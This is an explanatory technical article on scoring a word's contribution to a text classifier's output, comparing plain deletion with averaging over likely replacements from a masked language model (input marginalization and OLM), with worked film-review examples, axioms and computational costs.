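# Scoring a word's contribution by averaging over likely replacements from a masked language model

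## Scoring a word by taking it away

An attribution score measures how much one part of an input raised or lowered a model's output. With text, the part is usually a word and the model is usually a classifier, which gives a probability for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, run the classifier again and see how much the probability changes. In 2020 two teams proposed a more elaborate method, which fills the gap with words that a second model rates as likely there and averages the classifier's outputs over them. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) called it input marginalization in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Harbecke and Alt (2020) called their version OLM in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. Pham, Bui and colleagues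 (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared the averaged score with plain deletion and found no evidence that averaging was better.

### Tokens, probabilities and what a score claims

Before either model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google language model of the same name. Its vocabulary has entries for common words, and its tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "##less"; the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Punctuation marks are also tokens.

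The classifier turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through its layers and ends with one raw number per label. The softmax function turns these raw numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which makes them positive and add up to one. To build a classifier from BERT, Devlin and colleagues put a special token in front of every text, add one layer of weights that maps the final vector at that token to the labels, and train the whole network further on labelled examples. Below, f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in question when the input is x.

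A positive score for a word is a claim that the word raised this probability, a negative score that it lowered it, and a score near zero that it made little difference. The claim is about one classifier's output on one text, not about what the reviewer meant or whether the label is right. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, points out that an explanation of a classifier's output can be correct even when the classifier is wrong. If a classifier labels a review negative because of an actor's name, the name should get a high score, even if that seems unreasonable to a reader.

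The score represents how much lower the probability would have been without the word. The difficulty is in defining what "without the word" means.

### A review with a hole in it

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sentiment classifier gives the one-line film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. To score the word "great", we need to know what that probability would be without it.

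Running the classifier on "It's also, clearly, fun." gives the output for a different review, one that is complete in itself and slightly cooler in tone. The classifier is a function of whole token sequences, and no token sequence means "this review, with no information about the fourth word". Harbecke and Alt write that the output for the incomplete input is "not accurately defined" and has to be approximated.

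So every method picks a stand-in, some complete input that plays the part of the review without the word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, stress that a choice of this kind sits inside every importance score, including the many that come without any mention of it. For text the usual candidates are these:

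- Cut the word out and close the gap, which leaves an input one token shorter. The result is the deletion score, also known as leave-one-out.
- Put [PAD] in its place, the filler symbol that brings texts of different lengths up to the same length. Kim and colleagues call this "zero" erasure, since [PAD] is entry number zero in the BERT tokenizer's list. Hase and colleagues test something else under a similar name: they set the word's vector to all zeros. An entry's number in the list is not its vector, so the two are different operations.
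- Put [UNK] in its place, the symbol for text that the vocabulary cannot represent.
- Put [MASK] in its place, the symbol that hides a token during BERT's own training. Kim and colleagues left this one out of their comparison, on the grounds that a target classifier never meets the symbol while it learns its task. Hase and colleagues include it.
- Put real words in its place, one after another, and average.

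Hase and colleagues add the option of leaving the token in place but setting its entry in the attention mask to zero, so that the rest of the network can't use it. This requires a Transformer (the type of network BERT is) and access to its attention mask. The stand-ins in the list, apart from the zero vector, only require feeding in a text and reading off a probability.

The family is a large one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of an input, and sorted them by how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they then measure, and how they boil the measurements down to a score per part. Deletion and averaging part ways on the first point. Both then measure the output for one label, and both remove one word at a time. This makes the dispute between them unusually clean: hold everything else fixed and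 the only thing left to argue about is the stand-in. (The critics' charge against deletion and fixed symbols is that they produce inputs unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where its output may be unreliable.)

### Two ways to subtract

The second comma in the review, the one after "clearly", shows how much hangs on the stand-in. Hardly anyone would say that this comma makes the review positive. Yet when Kim and colleagues put [PAD] in its place, the probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890. The *probability difference* is the plain subtraction:

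0.979 − 0.890 = 0.089

The *log-odds difference* takes a detour. It first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), then takes the logarithm to base 2, and only then subtracts:

log₂(0.979/0.021) − log₂(0.890/0.110) = 5.543 − 3.016 = 2.527

The score is measured in bits, where one bit is a halving of the odds. Here the odds that the review is positive fell from about 47:1 to about 8:1, or about two and a half bits. This measure is also known as the weight of evidence.

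Kim and colleagues also print the classifier's output for two real words in the comma's place. The same arithmetic on their figures gives:

| In place of the comma | Classifier's output | Probability difference | Log-odds difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [PAD] | 0.890 | 0.089 | 2.53 |
| "a" | 0.977 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 0.522 | 5.79 |

With the same classifier, the comma's score ranges from 0.002 to 0.522 depending on which word replaces it, so a single real word is evidently no safer a replacement than [PAD]. "Clearly not great fun" is good English, but the drop it causes has more to do with "not" than with the comma. The averaging method handles this by weighting each replacement by its probability in that place. Its marginalisation score is f(x) minus the weighted mean output over the replacements. BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 there and "not" 0.002, so "not"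 counts for less than a quarter as much as "a".

Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities, while Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds. Pham and colleagues compute both the averaged score and the deletion score in log-odds, so that a difference in units would not affect the comparison.

Both measures rank the words within a single text in the same order, because f(x) is the same for every word and both measures grow as the second term shrinks. This holds if one averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as Kim and colleagues do. The sizes of the scores can still differ. A fall from 0.589 to 0.500 is also a probability difference of 0.089, but it comes to only 0.52 bits in log-odds, about a fifth of the comma's score. Log-odds stretch the scale near zero and one, where most of a confident classifier's outputs lie. Comparisons of scores across texts, or averages over a whole dataset,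 can therefore differ between the two measures.

The probability difference is also bounded between −1 and 1. For any word, the scores for all the labels add up to zero, because any probability the word adds to one label comes from the others. Harbecke and Alt formally require this sum to be zero and call the requirement the class zero-sum axiom. Log-odds differences satisfy it when there are two labels but in general not when there are three. They also become infinite if the classifier returns a probability of exactly zero or one, so users of the measure have to move such values slightly inward before taking logarithms.

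### Where the likely words come from

The probabilities of 0.009 and 0.002 come from a masked language model, which learns to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. BERT is the standard example. Devlin and colleagues trained it on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced 80 per cent of those with [MASK], swapped 10 per cent for random tokens and left the other 10 per cent unchanged. The model had to predict the original token at each picked position. This training needs no human labels because the correct answers are the original tokens. Devlin and colleagues included random and unchanged tokens so that the model would not depend on [MASK], which doesn't appear when a user later trains BERT further for a task such as sentiment classification.

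To use the trained model on the review, we first replace the token to be scored with [MASK], so that the input becomes "It's also, clearly [MASK] great fun." We then run BERT on this input and take the final vector at the masked position. From that vector, the output layer computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Pham and colleagues use BERT base uncased (the smaller of the two original sizes, without capital letters), which has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens; Devlin and colleagues round this number to 30,000. The output is therefore 30,522 probabilities that add up to one, including those for "a" and "not". Many of the other tokens make no sense in that position and get probabilities close to zero.

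A masked language model predicts a replacement from the text on both sides, while a left-to-right model, such as the original GPT, uses only the text before it. For the comma after "clearly" in the review, a left-to-right model would use only "It's also, clearly". A masked model also uses "great fun", so a replacement has to fit both halves of the sentence.

The method uses two separate models. The masked language model supplies the replacement words and their probabilities, and it has not been trained to classify sentiment. The target model, which is the one being explained, supplies f(x) and the output for each replacement. The target need not resemble BERT. Kim and colleagues also explain an LSTM and a convolutional network, which are older designs. Often, though, the target is a BERT trained further on film reviews, so the two models have a common origin but different weights.

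### The idea before 2020

Averaging over possible values is older than BERT and did not start with text. *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko, 2008) scores each feature of an input by how much the prediction changes when that feature is unknown. In a table of patients with a column for age, one can't delete a patient's age as one can delete a word from a sentence, because the classifier expects a value in every column. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), which builds on this work, describes three solutions from the 2008 paper. One can mark the value as unknown, which few classifiers allow, retrain the classifier without the column, which is infeasible for a deep network with many features, or simulate the absence by averaging the predictions over every possible age.

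Statisticians call this last step marginalising. They sum over all the values a quantity could take, weighting each by its probability, so the result no longer depends on that quantity. In word scoring, "marginal" refers only to a sum over the words that could stand in one place, and the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The "marginal likelihood" used in Bayesian model comparison is instead a sum (or integral) over a model's possible parameter settings. It gives the probability of the observed data under that model and is used to compare the model with its rivals.

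Ideally, each age would be weighted by its probability given the rest of the patient's record, but estimating that probability becomes infeasible when there are many features. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko therefore treated the feature as independent of the others and weighted each value by how often it occurs in the data. As a result, a record that mentions a retirement pension might get a schoolchild's age.

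Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to images, where the shortcut is especially crude because a pixel usually looks much like its neighbours. They replaced small patches of an image with samples that depended on the surrounding pixels. Each patch was typically a square of 10 by 10 pixels inside one of 14 by 14, and they drew ten samples for it from a multivariate normal distribution. They called this conditional sampling. They called the alternative, which ignores the surroundings, marginal sampling, a confusing name because both procedures marginalise. Conditional sampling gave scores that were more concentrated on the object in the picture. It also had a side effect that they counted as a gain, which was that a pixel now scored high only if it both mattered to the class and was hard to predict from its neighbours. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

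Methods for text had mostly replaced the erased word with a fixed symbol. Kim and colleagues trace this practice to a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, who set the erased token to zero. The 2008 method had to work without the probability of each value given the rest of the input. That probability is hard to obtain for a patient's age or a patch of pixels, but a masked language model outputs it for words, and by 2020 anyone could download such a model.

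## How averaging over likely replacements gives a score

Deletion measures how the classifier's output changes when a word is removed. Kim and colleagues instead ask how the output would change if other words stood in the same place. Harbecke, whose thesis describes OLM in more detail, asks, "What additional information does this feature give to the model for classification?" Their questions lead to the same procedure, which uses nothing from the target model except its output probabilities.

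### From a masked position to a number

Let x be the text and x₋ᵢ the same text with a hole at position i. Scoring the token at position i takes five steps:

1. Put [MASK] at position i and run the masked language model once. This gives a probability p(w | x₋ᵢ) for every token w in the vocabulary.
2. Put one candidate w into the hole and run the target model on the completed text. Call its output f(x₋ᵢ, w).
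3. Do the same for the other candidates.
4. Multiply each output by the probability of its candidate and add up the products. The total is the weighted average.
5. Compare the weighted average with f(x), the output for the original text.

The original token is also a candidate, weighted by the probability the masked language model gives it. After step 5, the procedure restores the original token and repeats at the next position.

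Harbecke and Alt write steps 4 and 5 as two short formulas, in which the sum runs over all candidates w:

f(x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w)

score of token i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Kim and colleagues derive the same average from two rules of probability. They want p(c | x₋ᵢ), the probability of label c given only the incomplete text. They first write it as a sum over everything that could fill the hole, and then split each term into two factors:

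p(c | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(c, w | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(c | w, x₋ᵢ) · p(w | x₋ᵢ)

The first factor is the target model's output for the completed text and the second comes from BERT. They then take the log-odds difference:

score of token i = log₂ odds(p(c | x)) − log₂ odds(p(c | x₋ᵢ))

The result is an approximation because the two factors come from separately trained networks. The derivation would be exact if both belonged to a single probability model. Harbecke explains that the right weights would be the probabilities of words in the task's own data, and that the language model's probabilities substitute for them.

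A replacement with a small weight has little effect on the average, even if it changes the classifier's output a lot. In the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with "a" adds 0.009 × 0.977 = 0.0088 to the average, and replacing it with "not" adds 0.002 × 0.457 = 0.0009. Although "not" more than halves the classifier's output, its weight of 0.002 means it can lower the average by only about 0.001.

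Pham and colleagues, the method's main critics, restate it in terms of causal inference, where the treatment is either to keep a word or to "realistically remove" it. In these terms, deletion estimates the word's effect from a single unrealistic alternative, while averaging uses many plausible ones. Despite their criticisms, they say averaging comes closest, among methods for text, to the effect one would want to know.

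### One word and 43 of its replacements

Harbecke and Alt demonstrate OLM on the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." It comes from SST-2, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Their target model is RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, which they trained further on SST-2 and which correctly classifies the review as negative. To score "forced," they mask it, draw 100 replacements at random according to BERT's probabilities, and average RoBERTa's outputs for the resulting reviews. Likely words are drawn more often, so a simple average already gives them more weight.

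They publish the most frequent replacements together with the classifier's probability for "negative":

| Replacements for "forced" (times drawn) | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| familiar (9), cold (3), low, old, quiet, yes (2 each) | 1 |
| young (2) | 0.99 |
| bold (2) | 0.63 |
| ancient (3) | 0.074 |
| real (2) | 0.0065 |
| warm (4), beautiful, nice, perfect, sweet, wonderful (2 each) | below 0.001 |

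Multiplying each output by its number of draws gives a total of 23.48 over 43 draws, so the mean output is about 0.55. The standard deviation is about 0.48. The output for the original review must be close to 1, because deleting one of its words lowers the probability by 1.00 after rounding. The score of "forced" on these draws is therefore about 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

This is not the published score, because the list leaves out the other 57 draws. The score would be 0.77 if the classifier had returned 0 for all of them and 0.20 if it had returned 1. Harbecke and Alt print only the highest score in the sentence, 0.76, and show the individual words' scores as shades of colour. They say that "forced" scores high under their methods but under none of the five others they tried, including deletion.

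Most of the outputs behind the average of 0.55 are close to 0 or 1. Of the 43 draws, 22 leave the review negative with a probability of at least 0.99, and 16 turn it positive with a probability above 0.99. Only the draws of "bold" and "ancient" fall in between. With a classifier this confident, the score is close to the share of likely replacements that would flip the label.

That also explains the disagreement with deletion. Deleting the first word leaves "condescending" in the review, and the classifier still labels the review negative. Replacing that word with "warm" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.0007. Many readers would find "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" rather negative, but the score describes only the classifier's behavior.

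### Why "glum" counts in favour of a film

Harbecke gives a fuller list for another review, "good film, but very glum.", to which the classifier assigns a 0.98 probability of being positive. The list covers all seven tokens and contains every replacement that came up at least twice in 100 draws. Averaging the listed draws gives these approximate scores:

| Token | Draws listed | Frequent replacements | Average output | Approximate score |
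|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 75 | good, nice | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| film | 55 | looking, news | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| , | 88 | the comma itself | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| but | 94 | but, and | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| very | 68 | not, still, very | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| glum | 64 | bad, short | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| . | 100 | the full stop itself | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Deletion gives almost all the credit to "good", with a score of 0.98. The averaging method would give it at most 0.43, and only if the classifier had returned 0 for all 25 unlisted draws. Harbecke reports 0.57 as the highest score in the sentence, so the top word must be "film" or "glum".

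For "good", the reason is that BERT drew "good" itself 34 times out of 100, and most of the other listed replacements are also praise. For "film", the reason is that the classifier's output depends strongly on the noun. It gives "good idea, but very glum" a 0.001 probability of being positive and "good news, but very glum" a probability of 0.018. Harbecke takes this to mean that the strength of "good" depends on the noun after it.

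The score for "glum" is the strangest of the three because a gloomy word counts toward a positive label. "Glum" scores high because it is milder than the words likely to replace it. The most frequent replacement is "bad", with 26 draws, and "good film, but very bad" has a probability of only 0.003 of being positive. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in a negative review, where "bit" weakens "disappointing". "Bit" receives a negative score for the label "negative" because more assertive words, such as "very", could have taken its place. In both cases the score compares a word with its likely replacements and doesn't measure the word's own sentiment.

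The method disagrees with deletion across whole datasets, not just on the two hand-picked reviews. Harbecke and Alt computed the correlation between the two sets of scores within each text, then averaged it over each dataset. The average was 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.60 on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was only 0.25 on CoLA, where sentences are labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The choice of method therefore changes which words appear important, though a low correlation doesn't show which method is right.

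Kim and colleagues also used the scores to find out why a classifier went wrong. Two of their models, an LSTM and a BERT, misclassified "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" as a negative review. In both models, "failure" had a high score for "negative", which suggests that the word's negative meaning outweighed the change in tone at the end of the sentence. They also scored 500 examples from SNLI, another dataset for testing whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a second (the premise). Tokens in the hypotheses scored about twice as high as tokens in the premises. They tentatively suggest that the model learned to rely on the hypothesis because premises repeat in SNLI while hypotheses vary.

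### Two versions of one average

The two teams arrived at the same weighted average, but they compute it and report it differently:

| | Input marginalization | OLM |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | token | word or punctuation mark |
| Candidates | all tokens with a probability above 0.00001 | 100 random draws |
| Comparison with f(x) | log-odds difference, in bits | probability difference |
| Same result on every run | yes | no |

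Random draws introduce sampling error. The standard error of an average over 100 draws is a tenth of the standard deviation of the outputs, or about 0.05 for "forced". A second run could easily move the score by several hundredths, so a small gap between two words with scores like these is weak evidence that their contributions differ.

A threshold avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. Kim and colleagues drop every candidate whose probability is below the threshold σ. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so they divide by their sum:

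p(c | x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ p(c | w, x₋ᵢ) · p(w | x₋ᵢ) / Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the tokens with p(w | x₋ᵢ) > σ. The paper's pseudocode omits the division. This may be a slip, since the text and the formula both include it, but anyone who follows the pseudocode will get wrong scores. For example, if the tokens above σ hold 98 per cent of the probability and the classifier returns 0.999 for the original text and for every replacement, the word makes no difference and should score zero. Without the division, the average is 0.979 instead of 0.999, and the word scores 4.4 bits, which is more than the comma received when [PAD] replaced it.

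Log-odds also make the score sensitive to small changes in the classifier's confidence near 0 or 1. For "forced", where the average is 0.546, an f(x) of 0.99 would give a probability difference of 0.44 and a log-odds difference of 6.4 bits. An f(x) of 0.999 would give a probability difference of 0.45 and a log-odds difference of 9.7 bits. To avoid infinite scores at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, Zintgraf and colleagues use a Laplace correction, which replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of labels. For SST-2, with about 70,000 examples and two labels, a probability of exactly 1 would become 70,001/70,002, or log-odds of about 16 bits.

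A word can consist of several tokens, but BERT fills each [MASK] with one token from its vocabulary. Harbecke masks the whole word and replaces it with a single token. He chose BERT partly because it mostly predicts whole words. Occasionally it predicts only a piece of a word, which distorts the sentence.

A more basic limit is that each replacement has to fit a sentence written around the original word. If we mask the verb in "it depends on the script", the preposition "on" stays and rules out most other verbs. Harbecke suggests treating the preposition as part of the information the verb carries. A method that replaces exactly one word cannot do that, use a longer phrase, or change the word order.

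### Measuring the spread as well as the average

Harbecke and Alt add a second number, OLM-S, where the S stands for sensitivity. It is the standard deviation of the outputs over the replacements. With μ for the weighted average from step 4, the formula is:

s = √( Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · (f(x₋ᵢ, w) − μ)² )

OLM-S does not use the original output f(x), so it describes the position in the sentence and ignores the word that stands there. If the review had read "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the surrounding words would be the same, so BERT would give the same candidates and OLM-S would stay at about 0.48 on the listed draws. The OLM score for the label "negative", however, would go from about 0.45 for "forced" to about −0.55 for "warm". This is why Harbecke and Alt do not offer OLM-S as an attribution score. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the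 output.

The standard deviation over the replacements helps interpret an attribution score near zero. Such a score can mean that the word at that position doesn't affect the classifier's output, or that it does but the output for the original word is close to the average. The word "very" in "good film, but very glum" is a mild example of the second case. Its score is about 0.04, but the standard deviation over its listed draws is about 0.17. Most replacements leave the output near 1, but "damn", which was drawn twice, lowers it to 0.018.

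Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. The highest OLM-S values in the two example sentences, 0.47 and 0.48, are close to this maximum. Outputs can spread this widely only if they split about evenly between values near 0 and values near 1, as they do for "forced". OLM and OLM-S often rise together. Harbecke reports an average correlation of 0.78 between them on SST-2.

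### What the axioms do and do not settle

Harbecke and Alt think that an explanation method should be derived from theory and not from experiments, because the aim is to analyse the model and not people's understanding of it. They therefore argue from axioms, which are properties that any attribution score ought to have, and prove that OLM has four of them:

- *Class zero-sum*: the scores of one word for all the labels add up to zero.
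- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input also give the same scores.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Sensitivity-1*: the score of a word is the change in the output when something occludes the word.

Class zero-sum is their own addition. OLM satisfies it only if the replacement probabilities add up to 1. If the sum is truncated and not divided by the total probability of the remaining candidates, each word's probability differences across all classes add up to the probability of the dropped candidates instead of 0.

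No method can satisfy both class zero-sum and an older axiom called completeness, which Harbecke and Alt take from a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues. Completeness requires the scores of all the words in a text for a given label to add up to the classifier's output for that label. The scores for all the labels together must then total 1, because the labels' probabilities sum to 1. Class zero-sum requires the same total to be 0, because each word's scores across the labels sum to 0.

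Harbecke prefers class zero-sum because some texts contain no evidence for any label. Given such a text, a two-way classifier might return 0.5 for each label. Completeness would then require the words' scores to add up to 0.5 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", even though none of the words is evidence for either label. Without completeness, however, the scores no longer add up to the output. The approximate scores for "good film, but very glum" add up to about 1.36, while the output is 0.98.

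The axioms do little to settle the dispute over averaging. Harbecke and Alt themselves note that other occlusion methods, including deletion, satisfy class zero-sum. The proofs of the other three axioms also apply to deletion, since none depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed word. Sensitivity-1 is close to a definition, and Harbecke says it basically restates the subtraction formula. The axioms do separate OLM from some methods that work through a network's layers, which can violate implementation invariance. They also count slightly against log-odds, because the logarithm breaks linearity.

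Harbecke's thesis also lists a stricter sensitivity axiom, under which a word gets a nonzero score if and only if the output depends on it. His proofs do not cover this axiom, and averaging can fail it. If some likely replacements raise the output and others lower it by the same amount, the average equals f(x) and the word scores zero. OLM-S would reveal such a case. Deletion can also fail the axiom, because it tries only one alternative, which may leave the output unchanged.

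### The number of runs

Deletion needs one run of the classifier for the original text and one for each token. For a 20-token text, about the average length in the sentiment data according to Pham and colleagues, that makes 21 runs. The full weighted average needs a run for each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries at each position, or about 610,000 runs. BERT itself needs only one run per position, because each run gives the probabilities of all the candidates.

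Kim and colleagues tested how much of the sum they could leave out. They computed scores with various cut-offs and correlated them with the scores from the full sum:

| Candidates kept | Average number per token | Runs for 20 tokens | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,522 | 610,440 | 1 |
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 63,720 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 15,820 | 0.9999 |
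| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 3,420 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 660 | 0.9928 |
| 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.9958 |
| 100 likeliest | 100 | 2,000 | 0.9823 |

Kim and colleagues settled on a threshold of 0.00001, which removes about 97 per cent of the work with almost no effect on the scores. It still leaves about 15,800 runs, compared with 21 for deletion. A threshold also works better than a fixed number of candidates, because it adapts to whether a handful of words are plausible in a given place or hundreds are. A threshold of 0.001 keeps 33 candidates on average, yet comes closer to the full sum than using the 100 most likely candidates does. By these figures, Kim and colleagues could have chosen 0.001 and avoided another 96 per cent of the remaining runs with a slight loss of accuracy.

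OLM draws 100 replacements per word but needs fewer model runs than that, because a repeated replacement needs no new run. In the published list for "good film, but very glum", the 700 draws for the seven tokens produced at most 213 texts that differ from the original review and so need their own run. The full stop, for instance, came back in all 100 of its draws and needed no new run. Harbecke gives a general estimate based on Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power α of its rank. If α is greater than 1, k draws produce on the order of k^(1/α) different words, so the number of runs grows more slowly than the number of draws.

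Pham and colleagues shortened the sum much further by keeping only the ten most likely candidates, which takes 200 runs for 20 tokens. One of their datasets, MultiRC, tests reading comprehension with texts of about 299 tokens. At 791 candidates per token, one such text would take more than 236,000 runs. The ten most likely candidates account for 81 per cent of the probability on SST-2 and about 90 per cent on the two other datasets.

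The shortcut changes the scores considerably. On SST-2, the top-ten scores correlate with those from the 0.00001 threshold at only 0.72 on average. In "rarely has leukemia looked so shimmering and benign", the score of "rarely" falls from 6.6 bits to 3.1. In another review, the score of "emotionally" rises from 0.4 bits to 4.1. The five sentences that Pham and colleagues print for comparison all have correlations of 0.80 or more, so they show closer agreement than the average.

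Even so, the two versions do about equally well on the deletion curve, a test that removes the highest-scored words and tracks how fast the classifier's output falls. The area under the curve, where lower is better, is 0.473 for the top ten and 0.478 for the threshold. Pham and colleagues considered this enough to justify using the top ten in all their experiments. Their case against averaging is therefore based on scores that differ noticeably, word by word, from the ones Kim and colleagues proposed. The similar results also show that the scores of single words can change a lot with little effect on a deletion curve averaged over a dataset.

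## Whether deleting a word misleads the classifier

Kim and colleagues developed averaging because, they argue, erasing a word, as older methods do, produces an *off-distribution* input, meaning one unlike the texts the classifier learned from. If the probability falls after an erasure, some of the fall may come from the damage to the sentence rather than from the loss of the word. Citing a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, they say that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on off-distribution inputs, so erasure would make unimportant words look important.

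If the gap itself lowered the classifier's output by the same amount wherever a word was deleted, it would raise every word's score equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking can be misleading only if this effect varies from place to place, which it plausibly does. Cutting "great" from "great fun" leaves grammatical English, as does cutting most adjectives and adverbs, but cutting a noun after "a" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Deletion could therefore inflate scores more for words that the grammar requires than for other words.

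### The comma and the masterpiece

Kim and colleagues' main example is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", which scores about 2.5 bits when [PAD] replaces it. They report that other punctuation marks and the word "to" also scored high with [PAD]. SST-2 includes sentiment tags for single words, and over 500 texts, the words tagged as neutral scored 0.175 on average with [PAD] and 0.053 with averaging over likely replacements.

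The comma example is weaker evidence about grammar than it looks. Replacing the comma with "a" gives "It's also, clearly a great fun", which isn't good English but hardly changes the output, so bad grammar alone evidently doesn't lower this classifier's output much. The symbol [PAD] is a more likely cause, since padding normally comes after the end of a text, not in the middle. Kim and colleagues never tried cutting the comma out, which would have left the acceptable sentence "It's also, clearly great fun".

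Some of the difference between 0.175 and 0.053 for neutral words could also come from many of them being easy to predict. The average includes the original word, so a word that BERT predicts with near certainty scores close to zero regardless of how much it affects the classifier.

Harbecke and Alt use a thought experiment to argue that deleting a word can mislead the classifier. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels every ungrammatical text "negative" and correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting the last word gives "It's a .", and replacing it with [UNK] gives "It's a [UNK].", both of which the classifier labels negative. Whether or not they express sentiment, many words in a positive review would then get high scores because removing them makes the sentence ungrammatical, and many words in a negative review would score near zero because the label is "negative" with or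 without them.

Their own classifier doesn't behave this way on the two reviews discussed earlier. Deletion gives almost all the credit in "good film, but very glum." to "good", so the classifier must still label the broken text "good film, but very." as positive. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending.", deleting one word, presumably "condescending", lowers the probability of "negative" by 1.00. The classifier then labels the remaining text, "forced, familiar and thoroughly.", as *positive*, the opposite of the label assumed in the thought experiment. Still, most readers would think a "forced" and "familiar" film is bad, so the output for this fragment may well be unreliable in the other direction.

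On the same review, replacing a word with [UNK] gives a maximum score of 0.35, compared with 1.00 for deletion. Of the two methods, only deletion can reverse the label, so evidence that one misleads the classifier doesn't show that the other does.

### What a low correlation can show

Besides the correlations between OLM and deletion, Harbecke and Alt report slightly lower ones between OLM and [UNK]:

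| | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLM and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| OLM and [UNK] | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Harbecke and Alt conclude that ungrammatical inputs change the explanations. The scores do differ, but correlation is symmetric, so the figure of 0.52 would be the same if deletion were right and OLM wrong. Showing which is better requires comparing both with a separate standard, and Harbecke and Alt themselves write that no general evaluation for explanation methods exists. OLM's sampling error also lowers the correlations a little.

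The correlations also don't show that bad grammar causes the disagreement. Cutting "film" from "good film, but very glum." leaves "good, but very glum.", which is grammatical, yet deletion gives "film" little credit and averaging gives it about 0.57. Deletion compares the word with its absence, while averaging compares it with likely replacements, and this difference would remain even if the classifier handled ungrammatical text perfectly.

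CoLA has the lowest correlations, probably because its classifier has to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Deleting a word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical, and a good classifier should then lower the probability of "grammatical". BERT's replacements mostly keep the sentence grammatical, so the averaged score can stay low even for a word the sentence needs. The training data for this task also contain many ungrammatical sentences, so a sentence with a missing word isn't as unfamiliar to this classifier as it might be to one trained on film reviews.

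### Outputs that training never settled

Hase and colleagues think the usual argument against off-distribution inputs is too weak. They credit its most concrete version to Hooker and colleagues, who pointed out that when a model does worse on inputs with parts removed, either the lost information or the shift in distribution could be the cause. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity doesn't exist for a single trained model, because replacing the word changed that model's output. They add that if the training distribution had included the altered text, training would have produced a different model.

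Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow the term *socially misaligned* from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. Someone told that a word was important to a classifier expects this to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But on an off-distribution input, the output may depend largely on things that person would consider irrelevant, such as the network's random initial weights.

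They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, we replace it with [MASK] and subtract the new output from the old one. Since each input is one word long, the new output is always the output for [MASK] alone. No training example contained [MASK], so the training data didn't determine that output. Suppose it is 0.5 after one training run and 0.8 after another with different initial weights. A word with an output of 0.7 would count in favour of "positive" in the first classifier and against it in the second, although both had learned the same thing about the word.

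Hase and colleagues propose changing the training rather than the removal method. In *Counterfactual Training*, each text appears twice in a batch, once intact and once with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random. Both copies have the same label, even if the decisive word is missing from the second. Hase and colleagues argue that a good model will learn to judge by the remaining evidence, and to be less certain when the missing part could have changed the answer. The classifier therefore directly learns the probability of a label given only the incomplete text, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues try to compute from two separate networks.

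Training the classifier on texts with tokens removed lowered its accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Hase and colleagues recommend this training with any of three ways to remove a token: hiding it through the attention mask, replacing it with [MASK], or deleting it. They didn't train with averaged replacements because that would have taken too much computation. Their argument therefore supports averaging less than it might seem to, since they accept plain deletion for a suitably trained classifier.

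Counterfactual Training can't help explain a classifier already in use, because the retrained classifier is a different model and its scores don't describe the original. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the initial weights.

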